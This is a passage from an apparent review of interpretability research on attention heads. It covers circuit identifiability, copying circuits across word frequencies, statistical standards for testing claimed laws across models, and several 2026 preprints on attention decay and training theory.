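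Translating the prompts changed the circuits less than changing the order of the names did. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits (the correlation with syntactic distance was 0.83), but this figure is based on only six pairs of languages.

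Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster also works on prompts from the other. Without that test, we can't tell whether two different circuits reflect two mechanisms or each partially describe the same one.

### Why several circuits can pass the same criteria

Wang and colleagues give a simple example of how this ambiguity arises. Suppose a model contains two circuits that share no edges and each solve a task, and the model gives the right answer if either circuit does. Either circuit alone then reproduces the model's performance perfectly. Two researchers could each find a different circuit and report different mechanisms, and both circuits would pass a test of faithfulness.

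In this example, a completeness test would reveal the problem. Removing the first circuit removes everything in the first researcher's explanation, but the model still performs the task. In a real model, there are too many possible combinations to test removing each one.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence can't single out one value. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that explanations of neural networks can be non-identifiable in this sense (described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. Some networks had several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal activity. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the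 size of the network.

More than one interpretation can fit the same behaviour. For example, a network that reports whether exactly one of two statements is true could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two procedures give identical answers, so only the network's internal activity could distinguish them, but Méloux and colleagues found that even the internal activity can fit more than one algorithm.

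Most circuits would still fail the tests, so some explanations are better than others. But when two circuits both pass, a difference between them is weak evidence that the model computes something different.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this problem directly in larger models by changing a prompt's words but not its task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. Induction heads do this, and the answer doesn't depend on what the words mean.

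The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the Pile, Pythia's training text. The most common words in each band are about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Every band contained 703 lowercase words with the same distribution of lengths, so that length would not vary with frequency. In a control condition, the researchers drew words from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are.

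An algorithm called ACDC found each circuit by testing the model's connections. It replaced what each connection carried with activity from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replaced the five repeated words, and removed the connection if the output hardly changed. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

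The table compares the circuits. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. An overlap of 0.37 means that two circuits of equal size share about 54% of their edges.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
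| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, by a statistically reliable margin. But circuits that looked specialised for one band worked almost as well on the others, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization". Most of the structural variation had nothing to do with frequency. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from one band, yet each of the three did about equally well on the others' test prompts.

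The edges that appear in all five conditions produce only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia 1.4B, probably because the model has several usable routes and ACDC does not always keep the same one. But adding the edges that appear in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The accuracy of this larger set, the shared core, is good evidence for a common mechanism. The core also contains the expected parts, since previous-token heads are overrepresented among the heads common to all conditions, and so are induction heads in the larger models.

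Another test added each band's specific edges to the edges common to all conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 points on the other bands. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself. These gains match the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges alone and the full circuits, so the added edges seem to include some that several bands share. The test is therefore weaker evidence about edges unique to one band than it first appears.

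Transfer also depends on direction, which the averages don't show. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words have more edges, including most of the edges needed for common words. Even so, a circuit extracted from common words alone would poorly describe how this model copies rarer ones.

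### How small a difference the test could detect

The tests could miss a small amount of specialisation. A circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The observed advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute them to the ablation method, because the advantage nearly disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This explanation is convincing for Pythia 160M, but less so for the three largest models. Their circuits hardly worked under zero ablation, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage rose to about 5 to 7 points but was too uncertain to be significant. The evidence rules out a large difference between bands in how well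 the circuits work, but not a small one.

A positive control showed that the procedure can find separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues, one for copying from the prompt and the other for giving an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads damaged copying while ablating MLPs damaged the memorised answers, confirming that the two rules used different components.

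In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control makes it unlikely that the procedure would miss two completely different routes, but doesn't show that the procedure would detect two similar ones in a language model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the last word from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched activity at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These figures come from late layers, where the model may already have worked out the answer, so they are better evidence that the models represent a finished answer the same way across bands than that they compute it the same way.

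The model's prediction settled later for rare words, 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. A claim about the mechanism could therefore hold for all the frequency bands even if its depth varies between them.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts in which the subject differs in number from a noun nearer the verb. Circuits again transferred well across frequency bands, and edges found in most conditions again reproduced nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference between directions reversed in four of the five models. The broad transfer therefore extends to a second task, but the larger circuits for rare words may be specific to copying.

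### Counting edges or counting components

How good a circuit looks depends heavily on which connections the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the connections the algorithm selected. If a component has at least one selected connection, a source-level test keeps all of its outgoing connections. For example, if a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes three, the edge-level test keeps three and the source-level test keeps all 100.

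For the edges common to all five conditions, this choice raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia 1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%, and by 22 points in Pythia 70M. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that source-level tests, which they say most circuit studies use, make circuits look far more faithful than they are.

This criticism applies to claims about edges. If the claim is only that a set of heads and MLPs is enough to perform the task, it is reasonable to keep all their connections. The 97% figure then suggests that nearly the same components can copy words from every band, even though no fixed list of edges describes how they do it. A strong version of that claim would also require showing that a random set of the same size performs much worse, because a set that includes most of the model would pass easily.

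### Whether a head keeps its label

A label such as "induction head" usually combines a claim about where the head attends with a claim about what its output is for. When the prompts change, one claim can hold without the other. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two heads in their circuit attend and copy like induction heads on repeated random tokens. In the Mary and John sentences, the same two heads attend in the expected way, but their output is used by the S-inhibition heads to locate the repeated name. A high score on random tokens therefore doesn't show that copying is a head's main contribution to another task.

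Head 9.9 changes in a different way. Its label, name mover, is accurate for both name orders, but different signals direct it to the name in each. A claim that it copies the recipient's name could hold for both orders, while a claim that it attends to the second item in a pair would hold for only one. A label should therefore be given with the prompt regime it was tested in until someone has tested it in others. These results come from one model and one task, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail.

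### Heads with fixed attention patterns

Some heads attend in nearly the same way whatever the text says. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (September 2026), Li, Tai and colleagues tested whether a model could do without calculating attention weights in the usual way for these heads. Halfway through training, they ran the model on a sample of text and ranked heads by how much their attention patterns varied between passages. They replaced the attention weights of the least variable heads with an average pattern and then continued training.

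In the compact version of this method, each head has one number for every position, $\alpha(j)$, and one for every distance, $\rho(i-j)$. The weight from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}$$

A large $\alpha(1)$ produces an attention sink on the first token, and a large $\rho(1)$ produces a previous-token head. No term depends on which words occur, but the head's output does, because its OV part processes the current text.

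Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with 1 billion. In the smaller model, choosing the same number of heads at random in each layer nearly doubled the increase, so the measured variation helps identify suitable heads. The heads chosen by variation mostly spread their attention widely, with 19.0% of it going to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers.

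The small drop in performance doesn't show that these heads were important. When both models trained on the same amount of text, fixing the heads' patterns worked better than removing the same heads. But in longer runs, removing heads chosen by their estimated effect on the loss worked even better. The rest of the model could also adapt during the remaining training, so the result doesn't show that fixing the heads of a finished model would cause as small a drop.

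The main limitation for claims about prompts is that Li and colleagues calculated the average patterns from the training corpus, a collection of educational web pages. A head that hardly varies on these pages might behave differently on code or random tokens. A direct test would calculate a head's average pattern on prose and measure how far the same unmodified head departs from it on other kinds of text. The prompts would have to be the same length, since length also affects how similar heads look across seeds.

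### The level at which a claim can hold

A list of edges from one extraction is a poor basis for a law about prompts, because another extraction from the same kind of prompt can give a substantially different list. A list of edges that recur in most extractions is more stable, but it is useful mainly for identifying a shared mechanism, since other edges may perform the same function.

Claims about individual heads can hold across prompts if they specify which part of the head's behaviour stays the same. A head's output when it attends to a name may stay the same even if the cues that determine where it attends change. A claim about its attention pattern needs separate tests on each kind of prompt, unless someone has fixed the pattern in advance.

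The computation is the most promising level for a general claim, provided the claim covers more than the model getting the right answer. For copying, the claim could be that previous-token heads mark each word with its predecessor and induction heads use the mark, whether the words are rare or common. This predicts what should happen when researchers patch or ablate those heads. But the prompts about Jack and Kelly suggest that GPT-2 small has more than one way to find a recipient, so a single account of that step may not cover both name orders.

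The results on copying also suggest that in Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the edges that recur in most extractions should reproduce at least 95% of a full circuit's accuracy on a type of word not used to select them, such as names or programming terms. If they failed to do so on new prompts, they would be a shared core only for the lowercase English words used to select them.

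## How to test a law across models and prompts

If the prediction about copying names and programming terms failed, a researcher could easily rescue it. They could leave out the model that failed, lower the 95% threshold or decide that programming terms don't count as words. A sound test prevents this because the researcher makes these decisions before seeing any results. It has seven steps:

1. Fix the model population and the prompt regimes, including what to do with training runs that go wrong.
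2. Select heads with a fixed rule, on data that the test itself won't use.
3. State the predicted value, the tolerance and the result that would count as a failure.
4. Choose controls that keep everything the same except the claimed cause.
5. Register the prediction by putting all of this in a public, time-stamped document before taking any measurements.
6. Test the claim on model families that played no part in suggesting it.
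7. Report every result, including failures and predictions that the experiment turned out not to test.

Exploratory research doesn't need all these steps, because it looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical estimates, makes the same exception.

### How many models a test needs

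Suppose a share $f$ of the models in a population would fail a test. If a researcher draws $n$ models independently, all of them pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect result:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If nine independent models all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 28%, so more than a quarter of the population could still fail. If one of the nine fails, the bound rises to 43%. With 34 models and no failures, it is 8%. To support a claim that the law holds in at least 95% of models, a researcher needs 59 models to pass with no failures.

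Testing each model on more prompts doesn't lower this bound, because the extra prompts provide no information about other models. Sampling prompts is also a problem, since a thousand prompts built from one template may give us little more information than a few would.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) retested a correlation from research on function vectors. Here, a function vector is the difference between a model's average activity on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task. An earlier study of three tasks had found that vectors transferred less well between prompt wordings when the vectors were more alike (r = −0.572). With 12 tasks and six models, the correlation lay between −0.20 and 0.13.

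### Models with common ancestors

The formula for the bound assumes that the models are independent draws from the population. Ten models trained with one recipe and different random seeds come close to this, but then the population is only models trained with that recipe. To test a claim about language models in general, researchers have to use the models that developers have released, and many of these are not independent because they share data, designs or even weights.

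Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model can keep the existing model's attention heads. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports that audio language models track speakers with the attention of the text model they are built on. A law that holds in the existing model will therefore probably hold in the new one, even if it fails in unrelated models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that shared an architecture but came from only six family trees. If all 21 passed a test, the formula would give a bound of 13%. But if relatives always pass or fail together, there are only six independent results, and the bound is 39%. A model's ancestry may not be clear from its name. The same study confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

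Models trained from scratch can still resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture.

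Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may not come from shared training. The study also measured answers rather than attention heads. Still, the agreement is a good reason not to treat models from different companies as independent. Shared data is hard to rule out because even developers of open models may keep their training data secret for copyright or competitive reasons, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes. Researchers should therefore report two bounds, one that counts models and one that counts families.

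More runs of the same training recipe can't replace tests on other model families. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) found a trend in how queries and keys change during training in 36 runs of small models. The runs covered three depths, three ways of setting the initial weights and four seeds, but all used the same text. The trend did not appear in every family of pretrained models. Over a full training run, it occurred early and then faded.

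### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

Companies that sell access to closed models usually let customers only send and receive text, so an outside tester can't read a head's attention weights or ablate the head. Kim and colleagues found that the size and architecture of proprietary models were not consistently available, so a tester may not even be able to tell whether a closed model belongs to the stated population. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't test even its answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 models, notes that some of them have already been withdrawn.

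A law about heads can cover closed models, but almost all the evidence will come from open ones. Open models are not a random sample of all models, since closed ones may be larger or use secret designs. The best remedy would be for developers to run registered tests on their own models and publish the results, including failures.

### Searching thousands of heads

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduced the mistake with a language model whose weights were random. Some components of the model's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to correlate significantly with whether the review was positive.

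A search through attention heads carries the same risk. Pythia 12B has 1,440 heads, so even if none of them does a certain job, about 72 will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each head would need a p-value below 0.000035.

Another solution is to run the whole search on networks with random weights and compare the best head in the trained model with the best head in each random one. Each random network has as many chances of a lucky score as the trained model, so the comparison accounts for the number of heads. If the trained model's best head scores higher than the best head in each of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

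Random networks also show which patterns come from the architecture. Language models tend to retrieve information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from the beginning or end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a similar U-shaped curve for untrained networks. A U-shaped curve in a trained model is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned, unless it clearly differs from the untrained network's curve.

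As a further control, a checkpoint from early in training can show whether a pattern needs the full training run. The mismatched pairs of matrices used to study OV parts show whether the pattern depends on how training coordinated the two matrices. An intervention can test the claimed cause. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, attention became sharper when the researchers forced the spread of the keys to shrink during training, and softer when they held the spread at its initial level.

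A large number of heads can also make a result look more certain than it is. If the 1,024 heads of Pythia 2.8B were independent, a correlation of 0.14 across them would have a p-value of about 0.00001. But *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a few heads are often enough to predict the queries, keys and values of another head in the same model. The heads are therefore not independent observations, and a tiny p-value within one model is not evidence that the result holds in another.

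### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

Many laws are claims that something stays the same, such as that a head attends the same way in code as in prose. To support such a claim, a researcher has to first decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the test may have been too imprecise to detect one.

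Suppose the claim is that previous-token heads give the previous token about the same average weight in prose and code, with a difference of less than 0.05. Across ten models, the average difference is 0.02. Whether this supports the claim depends on the standard error, which measures how precise that average is. The usual equivalence test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

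| Standard error | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | −0.070 to 0.110 | No | −0.053 to 0.093 | No |
| 0.010 | −0.003 to 0.043 | No | 0.002 to 0.038 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.009 to 0.031 | Yes | 0.011 to 0.029 | Yes |

In the first row, the experiment is inconclusive. In the last, the difference is real but too small to matter. The researcher must choose the margin beforehand, as with the tolerance ε in the template.

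A failure to find heads of a certain kind can also have a mundane cause. *Inherited Heads* re-examined a report that two families of vision-language models lack "gaze heads". The original study had used these heads to steer other models towards one panel of a six-panel image. In Bunny, one of the two families, steering worked 8.3% of the time, below the 16.7% expected by chance. The original authors suspected that the part of the model that processes images determines whether such heads form.

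But some models' software crops images to their centre, which would have removed four of the six panels. No head could have directed attention to a missing panel, so the failure would not be evidence about which heads the model has. Researchers can check for this by asking the model to describe all six panels before testing its heads.

### What registration can reveal

Before running any experiments, Nadaf predicted how accurately function vectors would make models from three families perform each of 12 tasks. Five of the predictions show why it helps to write down a range.

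| Task | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.823–0.982 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.845–1.000 |
| First letter of a word | 0.05–0.20 | 0.358–0.777 |
| Capitalising a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.030–0.865 |
| Reversing a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.028–0.393 |

Nadaf reports that results on the first two tasks far exceeded the predictions and that results for first letters and capitals contradicted them. The paper says word reversal behaved as predicted, but the highest score on that task was nearly five times the top of the predicted range. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the paper gives the range.

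The accuracies were also the best Nadaf found across all the layers and steering strengths tried, which tends to inflate them. A stricter registration would have specified the layer and strength in advance or required choosing them on separate data.

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) gives a good example of responding to a failed prediction. The researchers expected the performance gap between models without MLPs and ordinary models to be largest when the answer had to come from memory. It was instead largest on tokens with little context to help. They revised their explanation and used it to predict a number for another dataset, which they fixed before starting that run. This prediction was correct. The study also lists one prediction as "not exercised" because the experiment did not create the conditions needed to test it.

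### A registered prediction about attention and distance

Three 2026 preprints apply ideas from physics or mathematics to attention. None is a refereed publication, so they are more useful as examples of test design than as evidence for their theories.

In the first, posted on the public repository Zenodo, Umphrey and Umphrey start from the observation that a head's attention weights tend to fall as a power of distance. If the exponent is 1, for example, doubling the distance halves the weight. They interpret this pattern with a theory from physics about systems that look similar at different scales and have a boundary, which here is the start of the text.

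The test used two measurements of each head. The first, Δ, describes how attention decays over short sequences of random tokens. The second, "valley depth", is measured over long distances and is related to the difficulty models have with the middle of a text. The theory predicts that heads with a larger Δ should have deeper valleys. The registered prediction was a rank correlation of at least 0.50 between the two, with a p-value of at most 0.00001. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the heads in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

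Six of seven models passed: Pythia 410M and 1.4B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Qwen2 7B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. Pythia 2.8B narrowly failed with a correlation of 0.46, so the claim that every model of this kind reaches 0.50 is false. If the calculation used all 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B and they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.51. A registration should specify how to treat such uncertainty, because without a rule researchers may be tempted to excuse near misses without also questioning narrow passes.

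The result is less informative about the theory. The theory predicted a positive correlation, which all seven models had, and the 0.50 threshold was added for the test. But other explanations also predict a positive correlation. For example, a head whose attention falls quickly with distance may have little left for the middle of a long text, whether or not the physics is right. Repeating the measurements on untrained copies of the models would show how much of the correlation comes from the architecture alone.

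The seven models are also weaker evidence than seven independent models would be, because the three Pythia models and GPT-Neo were trained on the same data. Even with seven independent models, one failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

After the failure, Umphrey and Umphrey traced the low correlation to layers 22–27 of Pythia 2.8B. They described GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the correlation was 0.96, as a matched control with a different training recipe. But the two models also differ in design, since every second layer of GPT-Neo can attend only to the 256 most recent tokens, while all of Pythia's layers can attend to the whole text. This could explain why Umphrey and Umphrey found two distinct groups of heads in alternating layers of GPT-Neo. A difference between these groups could also produce a high correlation across the whole model.

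They then fitted a fuller version of the theory with three parameters per head, including one, λ, for the effect of the boundary. This version described attention better than a simple power law for 88–94% of the heads they classed as following the theory. But the registered correlation weakened when they used the new estimates of Δ. Combining Δ and λ predicted valley depth better than Δ alone, but the relation between λ and valley depth mostly had the opposite sign from the one predicted.

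Umphrey and Umphrey report these problems and discuss what they would change in a new registration. They chose the fuller model after seeing the failure, so its better fit is a hypothesis still to be tested. But the unexpected sign of λ already counts against the theory in its current form.

### A formula for the decay of attention

*Predicting How Transformers Attend* (2026), also on Zenodo, proposes a formula for the exponent itself. It concerns models with rotary position embeddings, which have a setting θ, called the base, that controls how quickly the rotations change with distance. If attention at distance $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\gamma}$, the formula for a text of $T$ tokens is

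$$\gamma = \frac{2\theta - T\sqrt{2}}{2\theta + T\sqrt{2}}$$

For θ = 10,000 and 2,048 tokens, γ is 0.75, so attention should fall by about 40% each time the distance doubles. The formula has no parameters to fit to the results, so in principle it is easy to refute.

The headline median error of 4.3% covers only the nine of 56 measurements classed as "non-anomalous". If the author defined "anomalous" in advance, without reference to the errors, the nine are a fair test of a narrower claim. But if the other cases were classed as anomalous because their errors were large, the remaining errors would be small by construction. In the extreme case, the nine would be the measurements with the smallest errors, and their median would be the fifth-smallest of all 56. The headline should therefore give the error for all 56 first.

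The preprint attributes the remaining variation to five factors, which account for 44% of it across 23 cases. But five random predictors would account for about 23% on average in a sample that small.

An experiment that varies θ provides better evidence because it changes the claimed cause directly. In models trained with θ set to 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, the largest error was 5.07%. But at 2,048 tokens, for instance, the three predictions would be 0.75, 0.97 and 1.00. The last two differ by less than the largest error, so the experiment would test the formula mainly at the lowest setting.

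The formula can also be checked without new data. It gives an exponent below 1 for any text, although the same preprint describes a regime with exponents above 1. For θ = 10,000, the exponent becomes negative beyond 14,142 tokens, which would mean that attention increases with distance. This happens because the formula approximates $e^{-z}$, with $z = T\sqrt{2}/\theta$, and the approximation turns negative when $z$ exceeds 2, although $e^{-z}$ is always positive. A registration would have to state the text lengths to which the formula applies.

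Attention may not follow a power law at all. According to the preprint, a power law fitted better than an exponential curve in 54 of 56 measurements. But *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a different curve in four models, where attention falls steeply and exponentially up to a distance of about 40 or 50 tokens and then plateaus. Fitting better than a pure exponential doesn't rule out this curve, which can also look like a power law over short distances. In GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model, attention levelled off after falling by 88–92%, and a power law with an exponent of 0.75 would fall by about 87% between 5 and 80 tokens.

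A good overall fit can hide large local departures. *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention* (2025) fitted power laws to attention scores as models generated text, and the median fit explained 60–80% of the variation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measured attention from newly generated tokens to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B. On average, this attention fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, but it oscillated around that curve by about 30%. The local exponent ranged from 0.42 to 1.38 over successive doublings of t. A claim about a decay exponent therefore has to specify the range of distances it covers and a tolerance for each part of that range, as well as for the average.

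### A formula for when chat output turns bad

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) derived a formula for how many acceptable outputs a model will produce before it starts producing harmful or false ones. They represent the prompt, the acceptable content and the bad content by vectors $P$, $B$ and $D$. A simplified attention head repeatedly averages the conversation so far, and the model produces whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with that average.

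If the prompt favours $B$, the first output is $B$, which then joins the conversation. If $B$'s dot product with $D$ is larger than its dot product with itself, each new $B$ pulls the average towards $D$. The output tips when this accumulated pull exceeds the prompt's initial preference for $B$. For a conversation with parts $P_i$, the predicted number of acceptable outputs is

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

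rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. Here $T$ is a scaling constant. Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with $B$ = (0.8, 0), $D$ = (0.9, 0.5) and a prompt part $A$ = (0.4, −0.3). With $T$ = 1, two copies of $A$ give $n^*$ = 2. Adding two copies of (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards $D$, lowers it to 1, while adding two copies of (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to 4.

Johnson and Huo tested the idea on six small models from three developers. Their main measure was whether the prompt's vector had a larger dot product with $D$ than with $B$. For "Is the Earth flat?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?", the dot product with $D$ was larger in all six models. If each model were an independent coin toss, six matching results would have a p-value of 0.031. But each developer supplied two models, and Johnson and Huo acknowledge that models from the same family share training data. If each developer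 counts once, there are three matching results, with a p-value of 0.25. The models might also agree because "Is the Earth flat?" contains the word "flat", which makes it resemble the false answer.

Johnson and Huo treat the formula's prediction as unreliable when the two dot products are nearly equal. They classed the prompt "Is it fun to hurt people?" as close to the boundary because only three models had a clearly positive difference. Making an exception for such prompts is reasonable if the cutoff for "nearly equal" is fixed beforehand. But the confidence intervals for most combinations of model and prompt included zero, so a strict cutoff based on those intervals would have excluded most of the evidence.

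Agreement between models on the sign of a difference also doesn't test the predicted number of outputs. To calculate that number, Johnson and Huo scaled the vectors to the same length, which makes $B\cdot B$ larger than $B\cdot D$. But their explanation of delayed tipping requires $B\cdot D$ to be larger. For the vaccine prompt, the formula gave a delay of four outputs even though the prompt already favoured $D$, which should have caused immediate tipping. GPT-2 did produce safe content first, but it is unclear why the theory predicts this.

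Johnson and Huo also compared their theory with an existing study of ChatGPT-4o, in which 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts were harmful. They matched four general features of those results, such as variation between topics, to features of the formula. Many other theories would also predict that harm varies by topic. Johnson and Huo couldn't calculate $n^*$ because they had no access to the model's internal vectors. A direct test would use open models. Researchers would register a value of $n^*$ for each new prompt, fix a rule for classifying outputs, and count how many acceptable outputs each model produces before the first bad one.

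## Laws, mechanisms or case studies

A good test can show whether a claim about heads holds, but people may still disagree about whether the claim is a law. The table lists the most defensible version of the main claim in each of the five cases. Its last column uses Goodman's standard (support for predictions about unexamined cases), Woodward's (invariance under interventions) and Mitchell's (degrees of stability).

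| Case | Form of claim | Models covered | Prompts covered | Known exceptions | Standard of lawhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Every model has at least one | Softmax language models with two or more layers and ordinary training on contexts well above 16 tokens | Repeated random tokens | None inside this domain; models trained on text with little repetition lie outside it | Goodman's; partly Woodward's, because changing the repetition in the training text changes the outcome |
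| Previous-token heads | In every run, one starts to form at about the same stage of training | New seeds of Pythia, 14M to 410M | English stories | None on timing; the layer varies between seeds | Mitchell's, for stability across seeds; Woodward's is untested |
| Sinks and dispersion | Theorems: the result follows from the assumptions | Sinks: one-head softmax models with a low enough loss. Dispersion: softmax attention over the whole text with bounded scores | Sinks: one artificial task. Dispersion: any text | None possible; models with ReLU attention can do the task without a sink | Mathematical necessity, which is stricter than any of the three |
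| Scaled idempotence | Every model has some heads that score at least 0.9 | Pretrained language models, 1 to 235 billion parameters | All, because weights don't depend on the prompt | None in twelve models; the share of such heads ranges from 3% to 11% | Goodman's, tentatively; Woodward's is untested |
| Copying circuits | A shared core of connections does nearly all the work for common and rare words | Pythia, 160M to 1.4B | Copying prompts made of lowercase English words | Circuits found with common words alone do worse on rare words in the 1.4B model | Partly Woodward's, because the core still works when the words change |

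These five claims describe what at least one head in a model does, what some share of heads are like, or what a group of components can do together, without identifying any head by its layer and number. Each claim also holds only within a restricted domain. Researchers have found part of that domain's boundary for induction heads and sinks through experiments that changed the training text or replaced softmax.

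The claims differ most in what supports them. The theorems are proved, while the other four claims rest on samples of models that often share data and designs. They also differ in how much they explain. Researchers know how two heads continue a repeated pattern, but nobody knows why training makes some heads nearly idempotent.

### Laws of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that deep learning will have mathematical laws, mainly about training and about quantities averaged over many parts of a network. They call the future theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics. Just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, theorists can often describe a network with infinitely many neurons per layer by how the whole population of neurons changes.

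Simon and colleagues want the theory to meet seven standards. It should start from the basic equations of training (fundamental), make quantitative claims (mathematical) and pass simple, repeatable experimental tests (predictive). It should also cover training, internal representations and final weights together (comprehensive), give insight instead of technical complexity (intuitive), help people build networks (useful) and be clear about where it stops applying (humble).

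Their best-known example, neural scaling laws, does not yet meet all seven. Within a family of architectures, loss on new data falls as a power of model size, training data and compute. If the exponent for compute were 0.05, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. This is a useful prediction, but Simon and colleagues say nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings. They also concede that most large-scale statistics of networks don't obey a simple general law, or at least don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

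Theorists better understand another regularity, which concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the most curved direction. When researchers train a typical network on the full dataset at every step with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to it. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance grows when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so the distance halves at each step, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so the distance grows. In real networks, this growth pushes the weights towards less curved regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists still cannot explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place.

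Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They consider interpretability mostly qualitative, because functions with a meaning are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula for telling dogs from cats by their pixels. They think learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but they expect it to help explain what interpretability researchers find, including how induction heads form.

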